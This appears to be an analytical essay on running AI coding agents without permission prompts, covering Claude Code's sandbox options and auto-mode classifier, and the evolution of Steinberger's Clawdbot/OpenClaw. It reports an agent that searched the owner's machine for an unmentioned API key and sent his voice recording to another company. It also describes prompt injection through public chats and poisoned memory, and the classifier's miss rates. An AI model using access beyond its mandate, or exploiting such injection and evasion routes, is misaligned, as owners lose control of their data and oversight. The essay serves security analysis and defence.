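The developer at Illuminated Computing gives Claude its own user account on his Linux machine and always runs it with the flag. Claude's account can't open his home folder, so his customers' secrets, his email and his signed-in browser are out of reach. Claude has its own limited database login, and the developer uploads its code himself. This setup needs no virtual machine and costs nothing, but it doesn't restrict the network, so the agent could still send out anything in its account, including source code. The developer's main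 worry is a bug in Linux that would let one account take over the machine, and he doesn't trust an AI to understand that exploiting such a bug is unacceptable.

A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, puts a stronger barrier around the agent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chooses to share. The user's credentials stay outside. The user can delete a disposable machine after an accident and start again, but the shared folders are still exposed, and so is any account whose password the user has put inside.

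*How My Mac Mini Server Changes How I Work* describes running an agent on a spare Mac, which can also run ordinary graphical applications. Its author gave the agent its own email address and GitHub account, and he adds that account as a contributor to his projects. The agent can't read files on his main computer or post under his name. It can still damage any project its account can write to, and signing the spare Mac in to his personal accounts would undo much of the separation.

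These arrangements suit programming better than the chores in Steinberger's essay. An agent in a container can write an app, but it can't restore a Mac's settings or tidy up its files unless the user gives it access to the Mac, which is the access that the title "Claude Code Is My Computer" describes.

### Auto mode

Auto mode is meant for people who want an agent to work on their ordinary machine without constant interruptions. Anthropic launched it as a research preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code decides:

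1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one that covers every Python script.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the working folder without review, with exceptions for a few protected locations and for the first read outside the folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.
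4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Edits in the working folder skip the review because the user can inspect them afterwards with git. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the contents so that instructions planted in them don't reach it. A separate check scans the contents and flags anything suspicious to Claude.

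Uploading a key is in a category that the classifier is supposed never to approve. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In a similar case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to an ordinary user but also the least certain. It is based on nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with attacks built to defeat it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after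 Anthropic made improvements.

Willison had rejected this kind of defence in his October talk. He said that an AI that detects attacks doesn't work every time and is therefore "not a useful security defense at all". That standard is reasonable for deliberate attacks, because attackers can keep trying. On one test of prompt injection, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who had 100 tries and could adapt succeeded 5–6% of the time. The standard is too strict for accidents, because nobody is searching for a mistake that the classifier will miss, and catching 83% of mistakes is much better than catching none.

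The 720 injection attempts against auto mode failed, but this is weak evidence for the classifier because nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. In the same evaluation, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in no-prompt mode, which has no classifier. That is good news for people who work as Steinberger did. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

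*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Claude Code users have some control, since they can write firm rules or tell Claude not to upload anything. The reviewer enforces such an instruction but may lose it when Claude Code shortens the record of a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a firm rule for anything that matters.

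### How much has Anthropic conceded?

Auto mode became the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, with version 2.1.228 on most systems. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283 it is the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations can turn it off, and automated runs through "claude -p" still start with manual approval, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes.

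Anthropic now agrees almost completely with Steinberger that permission prompts are tedious. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But Anthropic still advises using no-prompt mode only in isolated environments. Even in that mode, Claude now asks before certain catastrophic deletions, including deleting the home folder, unless the user turns this off too. That prompt would probably have appeared before the December 2025 accident.

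Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who were using the flag, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Some of its customers still approve certain actions by hand. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, checks each step when Claude is working on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people.

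## How much of Clawdbot's design was already in the essay

Less than six months after the essay, Steinberger began turning the same kind of setup into a personal assistant he could reach from his phone. He called it Clawdbot until Anthropic asked him to change the name because it sounded too much like Claude. Willison dates the first commit to 25 November 2025. By mid-February 2026 the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks. Steinberger traces the idea to a different experiment, although in hindsight Clawdbot looks like an extension of the setup in the essay.

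### Two experiments and a prototype

Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had wanted the assistant "since April." In the spring of 2025 he loaded his WhatsApp messages into OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could take in a very large amount of text at once, and asked it questions such as "What makes this friendship meaningful?" He sent some of the answers to his friends, who got teary-eyed. This program could only answer questions about old messages. Steinberger moved on because he assumed that the big AI companies would all build proper assistants.

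His next step towards Clawdbot was VibeTunnel, which he built with Armin Ronacher and another developer in about 24 hours, using Claude Code. All three wanted to check on their agents while away from their desks. The program shows a Mac terminal's output on a web page and sends back what the user types there. steipete's *VibeTunnel* gives the example of someone at lunch who sees that an agent has finished a job and gives it the next one. But the user still has to read a terminal, on whatever device they have with them. Steinberger later said that neither this nor the WhatsApp experiment had felt right.

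By November he was annoyed that nobody had built the assistant he wanted. His own prototype took an hour and worked like this:

1. Steinberger sent a WhatsApp message from his phone.
2. A small program on his computer received it and started Claude Code with the option "-p", which runs a single request without opening the interactive screen.
3. Claude Code did the work, running whatever commands it needed.
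4. The program took Claude Code's final text and sent it back as a WhatsApp reply.

It was slow because Claude Code had to start up again for every message. Steinberger spent a few more hours adding support for images so that he could, for example, photograph an event poster and ask whether he was free that day. He called the result WhatsApp Relay.

Nobody sits at the terminal to answer permission prompts in this arrangement, so Steinberger must have approved the agent's commands in advance, with the flag from the essay or some broad rule. He could have sent each prompt to his phone instead, as OpenClaw can today, but that would have taken more than an hour to build and made the relay much more tedious to use.

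### The voice message in Marrakesh

Steinberger used the relay on a trip to Marrakesh for a friend's birthday. The internet was shaky, but WhatsApp kept working, and he used the agent to translate things and find places to go. While out walking, he sent a voice message asking about a restaurant because typing was a nuisance. He had set up the relay for text and images only, so he was surprised to see the typing indicator appear. About thirty seconds later, the agent answered.

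He asked how it had done that. The agent replied that the file it received had no extension, so it had read the header, the opening bytes that identify the format, and found compressed audio. It converted the audio with ffmpeg, a common media tool, then looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, which Steinberger hadn't installed. It found an OpenAI key on the machine, so it uploaded the recording to OpenAI with curl, a command for transferring data over the internet, and got back a transcript.

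Steinberger was especially impressed that the agent hadn't tried to install Whisper, which would have taken too long because it meant downloading a model. He thinks a model that is very good at coding has to be good at solving problems in general. The story is better evidence for the essay's thesis than restoring a Mac was, because his computer had no ready-made program for the job and the agent combined ordinary commands to do something he hadn't planned for.

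The agent also searched his computer for a key he hadn't mentioned, charged a transcription to his account and sent a recording of his voice to another company. Steinberger was happy with all of this, but he found out only because he asked. WhatsApp showed him just the reply, whereas a terminal would have shown him the commands as they ran.

A sandbox that hid the key or blocked uploads to sites he hadn't approved would have prevented the transcription. He could have provided a transcription tool with its own limited key, but that would have helped only with audio, and the agent had won him over by its ability to handle things he hadn't foreseen. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about OpenClaw, says the "fundamental tension" in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

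### The essay and Clawdbot compared

By January 2026 the relay had become Clawdbot, and Steinberger had added much more than a chat window.

| Feature | The essay's setup, June 2025 | Clawdbot, January 2026 | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever its user can reach on one Mac | The same, plus chat accounts, household devices and a second computer | Mostly not |
| Way of acting | Shell commands | Shell commands, many of them for tools Steinberger built | No |
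| Approval for each step | None | None | No |
| Who can send it text | Steinberger gives the orders, but the agent also reads files and web pages | Anyone in a chat that the agent has joined | Yes |
| Running unattended | Until it finishes a job he has given it | A timer also starts it every few minutes | Yes |
| Memory | The current session and any files he tells it to read | Notes about its user and itself, which it keeps up to date | Yes |

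Steinberger preferred shell commands when many developers were connecting their agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing a service's functions to a model. In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, transcribed on Metacast's *The creator of Clawd* (2026), he calls MCP "a crutch". A model has to load the descriptions of all the functions when a session begins, and it then receives each answer in full. If he asks whether it is raining in London, the model also gets the temperature, the wind and some fifty other things. With a command-line tool, the model can send the output through a second command that keeps only the information about rain.

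By Steinberger's figures, which Willison quotes from October 2025, GitHub's MCP connection used up 23,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), while the "gh" command did basically the same things and took up no space until the agent used it. When his interviewer suggested that MCP would improve with time, Steinberger agreed that companies were working on it but said that he still couldn't chain several calls into one script. So he wrote command-line tools, which he called his "army", for Google's services, his lamps, his music and his bed.

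The essay anticipates how Clawdbot acts on a computer, and the first prototype was Claude Code with WhatsApp attached. It is harder to argue that the essay anticipates the assistant, because in June Steinberger envisioned developers directing powerful systems, not a friend on the phone who knows your calendar. Many other people were also running Claude Code without prompts, so the setup alone doesn't explain why he built Clawdbot.

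The dates also suggest that Clawdbot did not develop directly from the essay. When Steinberger published the essay, he had been using the flag for two months, so he started around April 2025, the month from which he dates his wish for an assistant. He was therefore pursuing both ideas before he wrote the essay, and he combined them only in November. Better models also helped. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the technology for an assistant "wasn't there" at first, and the agent in Marrakesh ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than any available to him in June.

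Steinberger doesn't claim to have invented much. When someone complained that OpenClaw had no magic in it, he answered that magic is often a matter of bringing existing things together "in new ways". That seems right, and the essay describes only some of the things OpenClaw combines.

### Strangers, timers and memory

The last three rows of the table change the risk more than the first three, even though an agent with full access and no permission prompts sounds more alarming. In the essay's setup, an attacker had to plant instructions somewhere and hope that Steinberger's agent would read them, whereas an attacker can send text directly to an agent in a public chat.

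Around January 1, 2026, Steinberger put his agent into a public server on Discord, a chat platform, where anyone could message it. The agent could read and change everything on his computer. He hadn't built a sandbox yet, so his only protection was a prompt telling the agent to listen only to him. Some visitors tried to hack the agent while he watched and kept working. In the Pragmatic Engineer interview, he called the idea "absolutely insane".

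That was weak protection against prompt injection, because a clever enough message might get the model to ignore the order. Visitors could also see the agent's replies and try again, which makes an attack much more likely to succeed. A much safer design would check the sender's account in ordinary code and discard everyone else's messages before they reached the model.

But the public experiment also made the project popular. Visitors saw the agent check Steinberger's cameras, control his home and choose his music. From the kitchen, he could ask it to check on his screen whether his coding agents had finished, and it could click into a terminal and type for him. A safely restricted agent could have shown visitors much less. In about a week, the project went from a hundred GitHub stars to 3,300.

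Steinberger added the timer so that the agent could wake him for an early balloon flight in Morocco. The agent, running on a Mac in London, connected to his laptop in Morocco and played music louder and louder until he responded. The timer, or "heartbeat", sends the agent a prompt every few minutes so that it can act without a message from him. One such prompt was roughly "do something cool and surprise me". He told The Pragmatic Engineer that this was "insane from a security perspective". Experienced Claude Code users often supervise an agent by interrupting it when it goes wrong, which they can't do if it starts work while they are asleep.

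Clawdbot's memory is mostly text files. When a new user starts it, the agent asks who they are and what matters to them, and writes the answers into one file. Two others hold its values and its identity, including its name and favourite emoji. The agent edits these files as it goes along, and can also edit its own settings and source code. Steinberger said he hadn't planned the self-modification much. He had told the agent how its software worked, and it could then change anything its user didn't like.

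An assistant needs to remember things from one day to the next, but Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points out that Clawdbot's memory gave text from web pages the same standing as the user's commands, with no expiry date. The company sells security products and has an interest in alarming people, but the objection is sound. Suppose a web page tricks the agent on Monday into noting that its owner wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. On Thursday the heartbeat starts the agent, which reads the note and forwards an invoice. In the essay's setup, the false instruction would usually have disappeared when Steinberger closed the session, unless the agent had written it to a file.

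### OpenClaw's settings today

Steinberger announced on steipete in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI "to work on bringing agents to everyone" and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. OpenClaw 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, came out by the end of August with contributions from 933 developers.

TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off by default in the new version. OpenClaw's documentation confirms this and adds that, on a standard installation with a single trusted owner, the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the settings as "full" for security and "off" for asking, and calls them "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself."

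OpenClaw skips approval prompts by default. The May 2026 version of its *Exec approvals* states, "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly," and the September documentation gives the same default. A reader of the July version could easily get the opposite impression, because it tells anyone who wants to avoid prompts to loosen two separate settings, and its sample configuration file starts from "deny".

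This setup resembles the essay's, and in some cases it is the same. OpenClaw can use Claude's command-line program as its model, and when OpenClaw's own approvals are off, it starts that program with permission checks bypassed too. An owner who chooses Claude this way and keeps the default setting is running Claude in no-prompt mode, perhaps without having heard of the flag.

Owners who want more protection than "full" gives can block all commands, allow only those on a list, have OpenClaw ask about the rest, or send the rest to an automatic reviewer first, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. If they switch on the standard Docker sandbox, the agent works in a container with no network access, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. Anthropic advised the same setup for the no-prompt flag.

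OpenClaw has changed most since the Discord experiment in how it treats strangers. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent. In groups, the agent responds only where the owner has allowed it, and usually only when someone mentions it by name. When comparing itself with a rival, the project now distinguishes between policies that its code enforces and policies "requested in the system prompt". Steinberger's order to listen only to him was of the second, weaker kind.

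Checking senders doesn't protect against a malicious email or web page that the agent reads on its owner's behalf. The project advises assuming that someone can manipulate the model and limiting the damage in advance. This is good advice, but the default settings don't follow it, since a manipulated agent with no sandbox and no prompts can do anything its owner can. OpenClaw doesn't accept a prompt injection as a security bug unless it gets past one of the program's controls. This makes sense for developers sorting bug reports, because they can't patch a model's susceptibility to manipulation, but it leaves the owner with the risk.

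Version 2.0 does make tighter settings more practical. An owner can give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and an approval now covers one exact command. If someone changes a script after the owner has approved it, OpenClaw stops or asks again. Services can receive protected keys without the model seeing them. A similar arrangement in Marrakesh could have let the agent use the OpenAI key without being able to leak it. However, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes that existing sessions without an access mode keep their old settings, so upgrading alone doesn't give them the tighter limits.

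The new setup program also searches the computer for AI access that the owner already has, such as a Claude login or an API key, and tests whether it works, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The program now does by design what surprised Steinberger in Marrakesh. This saves people from copying keys by hand, but it also shows how easily a program with its user's rights can find them.

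Large companies now sell personal agents that can work in their customers' accounts, and TechSpot thinks most people have already moved to such agents in apps they pay for. OpenClaw's main attraction is that users can run it on their own hardware and choose their own model, though InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* notes that they must also handle more of the security.

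Steinberger has since moved away from the arrangement in the essay's title. InfoQ quotes him as saying that coding agents running on a developer's own machine now "feel like relics of the past". Version 2.0 lets several people work with one agent in a shared session, and his team used such an agent to build the release. Anyone who can message a shared agent can use all its tools, so OpenClaw recommends sharing one only among people who trust each other.
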